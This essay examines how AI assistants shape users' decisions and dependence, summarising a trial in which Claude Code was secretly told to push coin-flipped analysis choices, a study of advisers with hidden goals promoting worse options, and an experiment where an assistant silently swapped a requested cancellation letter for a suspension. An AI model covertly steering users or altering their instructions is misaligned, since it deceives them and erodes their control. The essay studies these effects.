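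Ana has formal authority over the choice of school because she has the last word. She has real authority only to the extent that the school named on the form depends on what she knows and wants. One way to measure this is to change the recommendation at random and see whether the decision changes with it.

### Fifty analysts and a coin

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert working with it still makes the important decisions about what to measure and how to interpret unclear evidence. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial of 50 professionals in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what caused what.

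Each analyst evaluated an advice service run by Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had joined the service, and the board wanted to know whether to expand it or stop it. It would count as a success if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but the board hadn't said what it meant by productivity. The analysts had to make four choices along the way, and both options were defensible each time:

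| Choice | Options | Analysts who went with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or count big producers more | 90% |
| Comparison | Changes before and after joining, or levels with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Coverage | Farms that joined, or all members | 81% |

These figures come from a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). According to the report, each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, which was enough to turn a success into a failure because the threshold was 3% to 4%.

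The analysts worked with Claude Code. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent had hidden instructions to raise that option and make the strongest case for it that the data allowed. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went against it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips, and according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), none of them guessed.

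Analysts matched the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored it. They therefore chose an option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when it favoured the other. The difference of 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83) was the trial's main estimate. Assuming that nobody picked an option just because the agent opposed it, about seven in ten choices would have been different if the coin had given the agent the opposite preference.

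The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation, where a fifth coin set its preference. When it favoured expanding the service, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it was opposed. Chance could explain a gap of that size (p = 0.069). But the agent had already largely shaped the recommendation by influencing what analysts measured. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices to predict whether an analyst would recommend expanding or stopping. They were right 82% of the time, whereas always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time.

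In 38 cases, analysts had already taken a side before the agent gave its view. They switched 60% of the time if it disagreed and 6% of the time if it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan, then gave the plan to Claude to carry out. Claude wrote the code but argued for a different option on two choices. The analyst agreed, replying, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

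Afterwards, the analysts explained their choices in a questionnaire without access to the conversation. They remembered most of their choices accurately. But 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, some nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident as those who had resisted at least once (71 and 73 out of 100).

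### How far the trial reaches

The agent argued harder than most assistants do because it was instructed to, so the 86% is a poor forecast of how often people follow an ordinary assistant. Ordinary assistants also favor some options over others. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it any preferences, it settled on the same five options in 91% of runs.

The trial also used only one model and one invented dataset. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Ana knows much more about her son than they knew about farms, so she might be harder to sway. But 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, mentions that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI had no reliable effect on how far the analysts followed the agent.

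Researchers register an analysis plan in advance so that they can't choose their tests after seeing the results. In this study, the researchers registered theirs only after the first 17 people had started. This is a reason for caution about the borderline result on the final recommendation, but it can hardly explain an effect of 72 points.

Other evidence favours the agent. Eleven analysts from the same pool chose to work without it. Reviewers who didn't know who had used the agent found serious errors in the work of six of these eleven, compared with three of the 50 who used it. The eleven were also slower, with a median time of 90 minutes against 65. The groups weren't randomly assigned, so those who declined the agent may already have been weaker programmers or less careful. But the gap is large, and anyone advising analysts to work alone to keep their independence would need to explain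 it.

In a smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while doing a data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, so they finished less. The two studies are compatible, because an agent can reduce errors on average even if the people who delegate most check its work least.

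### Overreliance without a wrong answer

It is difficult to establish that the analysts relied on the agent too much. Researchers usually define overreliance as accepting wrong advice and underreliance as rejecting right advice, so both definitions need a correct answer to compare the advice with. Neither yield per hectare nor yield per unit of cost is the wrong measure of productivity, so the choice between them has no correct answer. The analysts could have followed the agent every time, and a reviewer looking for mistakes would have found none.

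Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to rate their options in everyday situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a close friend. The researchers designed one of the four options to be best, so it is possible to say what people lost by following bad advice. Some AI advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight times. At least three quarters of participants still called these advisers helpful.

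The analysts may have lost nothing in any single analysis, since a coin picks between two equally defensible options as well as an expert does. Even there, an expert's hunch about which measure suits a farm may contain experience she can't easily put into words. It is much harder to argue that nothing is lost across many analyses. Fifty analysts with their own hunches would disagree, and a board that read all their reports would learn that the answer depends on how one measures productivity. If they all used one model that tended toward the same choices, they would mostly agree, and the board might take this for confirmation. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of such a false consensus.

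Exam results may likewise be a poor measure of what Ana wants from a school, and she can only find that out by noticing that there was a choice.

### Persuaded, or just going along

On a charitable reading, the agent made an honest case with good arguments, and the analysts, who were open to argument and had no settled view of farm productivity, accepted it. They later repeated its arguments, as one would expect of people who found them convincing. Few of them mentioned the agent, but this isn't suspicious, since people asked why they chose something usually give the reason and not the name of whoever thought of it. On this reading the recommendation was the analysts' own, much as a reader's opinion is his own even if he got it from a book.

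Other details suggest that many simply went along with the agent's advice. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The man who gave up a plan he had spent 40 minutes on didn't say what had changed his mind. People can also repeat an argument they never weighed, especially when they have to give a reason on a questionnaire and remember only the agent's.

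The 86% agreement could mean that the analysts were persuaded or that they just went along, because the agent always gave its preference and its reasons together. An experiment could separate these explanations by having half the agents argue as before and the other half say only "I'd use yield per hectare". If the reasons had persuaded the analysts, agreement in the second group should fall a long way towards 50%. If it stayed near 86%, people were going along. The researchers could also give the analysts similar data a month later, with no agent. Those persuaded by the argument should use the same measure again or be able to explain why it no longer fits, while those who went along would probably go back to their old habits.

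*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a study that separated conclusions from reasons differently, by having each participant compare three advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser matched both the decision the participant's values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. Participants then considered which, if any, they would consult, let draft a message, or allow to act for them. Someone who would let the second adviser act for them cares more about getting the expected answer than about how the adviser reached it.

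The analysts may have been persuaded without having real authority over the choice. A juror who hears only the prosecution may reason well and convict on good evidence. But if the same juror would have acquitted after hearing only the defence, whoever chooses which lawyer speaks has a great deal of control over the verdict. In the analysts' trial, a coin flip determined which side they heard. If they were persuaded, they weren't being lazy, but the coin flip still had much the same influence on their choices.

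### Deciding what and deciding how

Anthropic's own records of ordinary use seem more reassuring. For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the company had a model analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

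The trial gives two reasons to be careful with this conclusion. One is that it is easier to tell from a transcript who stated a decision than who brought it about. If an analyst types "use yield per hectare" after the agent has recommended it for three paragraphs, a reader could fairly attribute the decision to the analyst, even though a coin settled it. In some of the 70%, the person may therefore have had only formal authority.

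Choosing how to do something can also determine what is decided. The choice of productivity measure, together with the other three choices, largely determined whether the board should keep the service, even though it looks like a technical detail of the evaluation. The same is true of Ana's choice of school. She decided that she wanted a good school and left the assistant to work out how to compare schools. Leaving the method to an assistant is safer in programming, where results are easier to test.

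People can leave more to an agent without having less control over it. In the sessions Anthropic studied, a typical instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for a novice. Sessions with people of at least intermediate expertise also reached verified success about twice as often as novices' sessions did. An accountant who specifies exactly which rules a script must enforce can let the agent write the whole script. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she is well informed, so she can delegate a great deal and still have real authority over the parts she cares about.

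### A million and a half conversations

Choices about a school or a marriage depend on a person's values much more than choices about code do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of situational disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude. They consider a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

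They explain the three parts with a plan to clear a forest for development. An assistant might convince someone that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts a belief. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment when that isn't her real view, which distorts a value judgment. Or she might know the facts and her own values but be short of time, and send a public comment the assistant wrote that doesn't express her position, so that her action doesn't match her values.

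Sharma and colleagues could seldom see what people believed or did after a conversation, so they mostly used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to measure the conversation's potential to disempower them. Severe potential was rare, and even the most common kind, the distortion of beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher for relationships, lifestyle and health than for technical subjects. In some conversations, a user asked for romantic messages 50 to 100 times or more, and Claude supplied the exact wording, emojis and instructions about how many hours to wait before sending. Some people who had sent such messages regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

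Among conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The models changed during that time, but the kinds of people who give feedback may have changed too, or users may have come to trust Claude with more. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than they did others. The researchers say this may be a warning about training models on what people like in the moment, or it may show that many people want someone else to decide.

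The low rates don't contradict the trial of analysts, because the two studies measured different things. Sharma and colleagues count deference as disempowering only when it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions that don't fit the person's values. If an agent honestly recommended yield per hectare to a person with no view about it, the case would probably not be rated severe. By the same standard, Ana's ten minutes with the school summary were harmless if she cares most about exam results. If she cares more about how much a school improves its pupils, the school she named on the form doesn't reflect her values, even though nothing in the conversation would have looked alarming.

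### Keeping more of the decision

KIberblick suggests that people write down their own view before asking for advice. The suggestion responds to the trial, where the agent gave its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions. The trial also offers some support for the idea. In the 38 cases where analysts took a side first, they kept to it 40% of the time when the agent disagreed, whereas people went against the agent in only 14% of all decisions. But most still gave way when the agent disagreed, and the analysts who chose to speak first may have felt surer than the rest.

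It may be better to keep that note away from the assistant, since models sometimes tell people what they want to hear. The evidence on this is mixed. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gave two coding agents data on whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Prior beliefs are a major reason why human research teams reach different results on that question. But when the agents were given an anti-immigration belief with the task, the average estimate barely moved for either one, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. In personal conversations, however, Sharma and colleagues found cases in which Claude confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution. People therefore have more reason to withhold their opinion when they ask about a personal matter, such as a quarrel with a sister, than when they ask about a dataset.

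She can also ask for the best case on each side. Herdağdelen and colleagues recommend that agents offer this, because they attribute the agent's influence in their trial to its "making the case for only one option", but they didn't test it. It could work poorly if the model writes a strong case for the option it would have recommended and a weak one for the other. A builder could reduce this risk by requesting each case in a separate conversation, without mentioning the other case.

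Ana can only ask for the other side of a choice she has noticed. She never asked about rankings by improvement because she didn't realise that the assistant had picked a measure. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) therefore suggests writing AGENTS.md so that the assistant lists the choices it made and explains why a competent person might have made them differently. This instruction doesn't guarantee a complete list, because the model may overlook the choices it makes most automatically. Even so, a list of four assumptions takes Ana a minute to read and gives her something to disagree with.

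Asking a second model is the easiest of these remedies and probably the weakest. The two agents that analysed the immigration data gave nearly the same average estimate, and their pooled analyses still varied less than those of human teams. If two models recommend the same school, Ana should be only slightly more confident in it. She learns more if they disagree, because she then knows that something other than the facts accounts for the difference and can ask what it is. A friend whose children went to a different sort of school might help her more than either model.

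All of this takes time, which Ana got an assistant to save. Herdağdelen and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which decisions need a person's own judgment, and to set aside time for those. Ana could let the assistant choose her broadband without reviewing the choice, and spend one of those weekends visiting schools.

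## How dependence blurs the line between operator and tool

Visiting schools helps Ana with one decision, but her assistant handles dozens of smaller ones every week. After five years she may well depend on it. She would still be its operator, with the right to instruct it and switch it off, but long use can make it doubtful that she directs it. She may lose the skill to supervise it. It may become so much a part of how she remembers and plans that treating it as a separate thing under her control no longer makes sense. Or it may influence what she wants, and then carry out wishes it helped to create.

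### Supervisors without practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained how people who supervise automated industrial plants lose the skill to run them manually because they rarely use it. Engineers automate what they can, and the operator mostly watches the automatic controls and takes over when something goes wrong. A practised operator brings the process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments. One who has only watched for months overshoots, so the output swings around the target, and he can't easily tell whether a fault or his own clumsiness is to blame. Operators also need to know how the plant behaves, which they learn by acting and seeing the results, and they recall this knowledge quickly only if they use it often. They usually have to take over when something unusual is happening, which requires more skill than average, even though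 their own skill has declined.

Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Following a computer's advice doesn't preserve skill either, because the operator gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

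The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported concern that later operators would lack their skills. Like those first supervisors, Ana used to do the work herself. She dealt with landlords and banks for twenty years, so she can often tell when her assistant has misjudged a letter. Her son might get his first assistant at twelve, and may never learn to spot such mistakes.

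Ana can also lose touch with her affairs while keeping her skills. Plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. After a year of leaving her mail to the assistant, Ana may write as well as ever but not know which friends she has neglected or what she promised the accountant.

The comparison with a plant has limits, because most of Ana's affairs can wait a day or two if her assistant breaks down, whereas an aircraft in flight can't stop. A gradual failure is more dangerous for her than a sudden one. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic system can hide a growing fault by correcting for it until the fault is beyond control. An assistant that moves money between Ana's accounts so that every bill clears could likewise hide for months that she is spending more than she earns.

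### Which abilities matter

Danaher argues in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* that losing an ability isn't always bad. He starts with the mathematician A. N. Whitehead, who compared operations of thought to cavalry charges, which are limited in number and best saved for decisive moments. Assistants seem to help people save their thought for such moments by taking over trivial matters. The writer Nicholas Carr objects that people who rely on machines for small thoughts may lose the capacity for large ones. In one experiment he cites, people solved a river-crossing puzzle faster at first when software showed them which moves were allowed. But those without prompts later solved it more efficiently, and eight months afterwards they remembered better how to do it.

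Danaher accepts that an assistant will probably weaken the abilities it replaces, but he denies that this settles whether to use one. His bank's software sorts his spending and suggests savings, and he now saves more each month though he no longer keeps track in his head. In his view, Carr has to show either that the loss spreads well beyond the task the assistant takes over, or that it affects an ability people value for its own sake. He also cites research in which people short of money did worse on tests of reasoning and self-control. An assistant that took over some of their burdens might improve their thinking overall. He advises people to keep practising a task if its main value lies in doing it themselves, or if the risk of losing access to the assistant is high.

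The budgeting example is unusually favourable to assistants. Danaher can see from his savings that the software works, so he needs no skill at budgeting to supervise it. Ana has no comparable measure of how well her assistant treats her friends. To judge that, she needs much the same abilities she would use to write to them herself. Those abilities can therefore be worth keeping even if she doesn't enjoy using them and never loses access to the assistant.

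### Skill after AI use

Most of the experimental evidence concerns people learning or practising something. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Bastani and colleagues had roughly 1,000 high-school students practise mathematics either with unrestricted GPT-4 or without it. Students with GPT-4 did 48% better than the others during practice, but 17% worse in an exam taken without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a tutor designed to support students' own work largely avoided this harm.

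Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found similar effects in adults after sessions of about 15 minutes. In three experiments, they randomly gave some participants a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers, then removed it and had everyone solve three more problems alone. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a trial with 52 mostly junior programmers, who used an unfamiliar code library with or without AI and then took a quiz on it. Anthropic reports that those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be chance. The average scores without AI were:

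| Trial | After working with AI | After working without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions with a pretest (585 people) | 71% | 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% |
| Shen and Tamkin, programming (52 people) | 50% | 67% |

The 17-point gap in the first fractions experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but someone weak at fractions could reach three by asking the AI, so the AI group may have kept more weak participants. When the researchers tested everyone beforehand instead, the gap shrank to six points. They also tested people immediately after removing the AI, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

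Results also varied with how people used the AI. In the second fractions experiment, participants who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. In the programming trial, four people who left all the code to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz, while two who had it write code and then questioned it about that code averaged 86%. But people chose their own way of working, and the more curious ones may have learned more with any tool. The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who had asked for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews effects ranging from clearly negative to clearly positive and finds that they consistently vary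 with who does the thinking, though it describes this explanation as unproven.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) suggests that users can learn to ask an assistant for fewer answers without losing access to them. In its experiment, 704 people practised fractions with an assistant that gave full answers only on request. Some also saw feedback on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a full answer and improved their scores on a later test without AI. Awarding more points for working with less help had no detectable effect.

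Other studies found no loss of skill. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game better with AI help, and without it afterwards they played about as well as people who had never had it. But they rated their success in the unassisted round higher than the comparison group did. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues that detected no later loss.

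Ana is more like professionals who already have a skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, which can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was not randomized, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the difference.

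Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Inexperienced endoscopists improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI, but their rate afterwards didn't differ clearly from where it started. The researchers found neither a loss nor a gain in skill. However, the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Because AI didn't help the experienced doctors find more polyps, they may not have relied on it much.

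None of these studies followed people who had let an assistant handle their letters or money for years. They give Ana good reason to think she will learn little from answers she simply accepts, but not much idea of how fast she would lose abilities that took her twenty years to build.

### Otto's notebook

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to see an exhibition, he looks up the museum's address, while Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto already believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If so, part of Otto's mind is outside his head, and it is odd to ask which controls the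 other, Otto or the notebook.

They didn't think that every handy object is part of its owner's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because

- he has it constantly and rarely acts on such matters without consulting it,
- he can get at the information easily,
- he accepts what he reads without questioning it, and
- he consciously endorsed the information in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure about the last criterion, since people also pick up beliefs without noticing. The memory files of Ana's assistant are always at hand, and after five years she rarely doubts them. An address she dictated meets all four criteria, but the note "Prefer morning appointments", which the assistant inferred and she has never read, fails the last. If we drop that criterion, she arguably believed that she preferred mornings before the thought had occurred to her.

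Even if we count the files as part of Ana's memory, her assistant differs from Otto's notebook. The notebook does nothing until Otto opens it, and he then decides what to do with the address. Ana's assistant starts on a timer and may act on its notes while she is asleep. Memories can also arrive uninvited, as when she suddenly thinks of a friend's birthday, but she still has to decide whether to send a card, whereas the assistant may send it. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, in *The Intercepted Self*, describe this as intercepting a person's initiatives. If an assistant tells her when to leave for a meeting, she doesn't have to search her mail for the address or check the map. That saves attention and spares her distractions, but she also takes less part in arranging her day.

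The comparison with Otto also becomes strained when the provider changes the assistant. Anyone who secretly altered the address in Otto's notebook would come close to tampering with his memory. If Ana's assistant were part of her mind, its provider would be altering her mind whenever it replaced the model. A defender of the idea could reply that a stroke also changes a mind without permission, and the brain was still part of the person before it. But no company decides when a stroke happens or profits from its effects. There is therefore a much better case for counting plain files that Ana has read and keeps on her own computer as part of her mind than for counting the model.

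The philosopher Don Ihde's *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990) describes such relations differently. People act and perceive through some tools, such as glasses, and hardly notice them because their attention is on the world. They deal with other machines, such as a chess computer, almost as they would with another being. Ana can relate to her assistant in either way. When she dictates a message and checks that the words are hers, she is acting through it. When it points out that she has turned Tomas down three times this year and suggests accepting, she is dealing with it as the source of a proposal.

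Habit can keep a user from noticing which ideas came from the assistant. After some years, Ana may read the assistant's draft as if it were her own first thought, much as the analysts in Anthropic's trial repeated the agent's arguments as their own reasons. She would feel that she was using a tool, even though the suggestion had come from the assistant.

### Wishes the assistant helped to form

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons, but not that those reasons have any particular origin. This leaves room for a circular kind of guidance:

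1. Ana controls her assistant only if it tracks her reasons.
2. Over years of use, the assistant influences which reasons she has.
3. So its behaviour may fit her reasons partly because it shaped them.
4. So it can pass the test of tracking by following its own earlier influence.

Suppose Ana would like to go out eight evenings a month, but her assistant, working from old notes, accepts invitations for only four. Each month it closes a fraction *k* of the gap by learning from her, and she closes a fraction *m* by getting used to a quieter life. The number she wants and the number it arranges both approach

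(8*k* + 4*m*) / (*k* + *m*)

If *k* is 0.3 and *m* is 0.1, she and the assistant settle at seven evenings. If the fractions are swapped, they settle at five. In both cases, the gap between how many evenings she wants and how many the assistant arranges nearly disappears within a year, so comparing the two at that point wouldn't show whether she or the assistant had moved further.

The assistant also meets the stricter tracking condition, because it responds to Ana's reasons. If she decided that she wanted ten evenings, it would start accepting more. But the condition doesn't cover how she came to have those reasons. The assistant could influence them, and her instructions too, as with the woman who deleted much of her prompt at her companion's suggestion.

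One objection is that friends and teachers shape us too. Danaher points out that people's preferences are "never of our own making", and that for centuries the Church restricted Europeans' choices more severely than an app does. Schiller and colleagues go further and argue that people become who they are through their relationships with parents, friends and others. If influence alone took away control, a woman who learned to love opera from a friend wouldn't be in control when she bought a ticket.

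Some philosophers conclude that where a desire came from doesn't affect whether it is a person's own. Harry Frankfurt thinks that depends on how her desires fit together now, including whether she wants to be moved by the ones she acts on. On his view, if Ana likes her quiet life and is glad that she likes it, her wish for five evenings is her own.

Alfred Mele argued against this in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) with a thought experiment about two philosophers at the same university. Ann works extremely hard because of values she has developed over many years. Beth is equally gifted but cares about other things, until their dean has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up eager to work and, on reflection, approves of her eagerness. Although the two now share the same values, only Ann's devotion to work is autonomous. According to Mele, this is because the brainwashing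 bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life and left her practically unable to shed her new values. A friend who takes Ana to the opera doesn't bypass that capacity, since Ana can listen and decide that she hates it.

In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), John Christman proposed judging whether a desire is a person's own by how it developed. It is her own if she didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. She must also be able to reflect on it without self-deception or anything else that impairs her reflection.

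Both accounts distinguish some of the assistant's influence from the rest. Ana can argue back if the assistant argues that she should spend more time with her children, but if it declines half her invitations without telling her, her wish for company may fade without her considering it. The hidden refusals are closer to what Mele calls bypassing, though they work more slowly than brainwashing and she could probably recover her old taste for company. Christman would ask whether she would have objected to the refusals if she had seen a list of them. She might not mind if they protected her daughter's exam term, but she probably would if the provider had found that people who stay at home use the assistant more.

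Christman's view is difficult to apply here because Ana has to answer with a mind that the assistant has been influencing for five years. The more thorough the influence, the less likely she is to object. He therefore requires unimpaired reflection, but she would need an independent standard to tell whether hers was impaired. Friends raise a milder form of the same problem, because people usually have several friends, who disagree with one another and have lives of their own. Schiller and colleagues observe that an assistant, by contrast, has no position of its own and exists only in relation to its user's circumstances.

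One form of such influence is what the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls "hypernudging", in which a system keeps adjusting a person's options based on what it learns about them. Danaher thinks this differs from ordinary influence only in degree, and is somewhat reassured that personalisation often serves preferences the user has already expressed. The circularity argument makes this less reassuring, because the assistant may have influenced those preferences too.

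### Dropping an old plan

An assistant may also keep guiding its user by a plan she has abandoned. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested whether people can change a direction set by their history with an assistant.

In one experiment, Yang tested six models. Each model and a simulated executive discussed the decision to remove an employee, Alex. The executive then reversed course, for example by asking for an email offering Alex the job back. GPT-5.5 wrote the requested text in all 45 of its runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4, mostly because it responded by requesting an explanation first. Without the earlier conversation, the five models Yang could retest wrote the text every time. When models complied, 36% of the texts contained unrequested changes, such as an apology.

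A second experiment measured what people do when this happens. Yang had 360 participants manage an imaginary $10,000 investment. They wrote a letter supporting it with an assistant, later chose to withdraw, and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling the investment. The researcher had scripted all of its replies. Three of the six versions were:

| The assistant's reply | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing |
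|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 53 of 60 | 0 | 7 |
| Reopened the question, citing the participant's own best reason for investing | 29 of 62 | 0 | 33 |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing this out | 7 of 60 | 45 | 8 |

People who received the suspension letter did not feel that the assistant had questioned their decision any more than people who received the cancellation letter they had requested. Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterwards that they now wanted a suspension, and 11 that they still meant to cancel. In an example of the circular pattern, someone who compared the letters with these final intentions would judge about three quarters of them faithful, even though none carried out the original instruction.

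The letter doesn't explain all 34 cases. Even when the assistant complied, 43% of participants ended up preferring suspension, compared with 70% of those who received the substituted letter. Yang recorded their intentions only after they had sent the letter, so it isn't clear when they changed their minds or whether they noticed the substitution. The participants also had no real money at stake, couldn't edit the letter, and had used the assistant for minutes rather than years.

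An assistant that remembers can also be useful for this reason. In one public report that Yang collected, a programmer who wanted to learn a project's design had told an assistant not to supply complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. This user had authorised the assistant to enforce the earlier rule. Yang recommends that an assistant without such authorisation follow the current instruction, though it may check whether the user intends the change. Checking has a drawback too, since only 61% of participants sent the letter when the assistant first asked whether they wanted to hear its view.

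### Four practical tests

Ana can't settle theories of autonomy before breakfast, but she can find out some things about her own position.

| Question | One way to try it |
|---|---|
| Could she stop using the assistant? | Switch it off for two weeks |
| Would she notice its errors? | Have a friend alter a few drafts before she reviews them |
| Could she explain a choice without it? | Justify last month's choice to a friend, and say what would have changed her mind |
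| Would she accept how it influenced her? | Read a log of what it suggested, left out and declined |

Whether someone can stop using an assistant proves little by itself about who is in charge. A person who does whatever the assistant recommends could still switch it off at any moment, while Otto, the man with Alzheimer's in "The Extended Mind", needs his notebook without being controlled by it, as many people need their glasses. Being unable to stop mostly indicates how strong the provider's position is. The harder it is for a user to leave, the more the company can raise prices or change the model before they do.

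Noticing errors is closest to Bainbridge's concern. In the programming trial, the largest gap in scores was on questions about finding and diagnosing faults in code, the skill a supervisor needs most. But someone can catch every mistake and still miss the AI's broader influence. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, points out that a writer may reject all of an AI's suggestions and still end up working on the questions it raised. Ana might spot every wrong date in her drafts without noticing that she has come to think of invitations as interruptions.

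If a user can't explain a choice, she probably just deferred to the assistant. A good explanation is weaker evidence that she decided for herself, because she may be repeating the assistant's. She would find it harder to say what would have changed her mind if she hadn't thought about the choice.

Only the question about accepting the influence deals directly with circular guidance, and it is the easiest to answer wrongly. Requarth describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listing prices of houses. The false prices influenced estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the students admitted the influence and the agents mostly denied it. In another experiment, biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's views on social issues, and neither warning them beforehand nor explaining it afterwards prevented the shift. Ana's impression that she still thinks for herself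 is therefore weak evidence without the log.

When she first sets up the assistant, she could also write down what she would be sorry to find in five years, such as seeing less of her friends. That would give her a standard the assistant hasn't yet influenced. She may have good reasons to depart from it, since people's wishes change. If she finds she goes out much less than she once hoped, she can't tell from the note whether the assistant steered her or she changed on her own, but she will know which part of the log to read.
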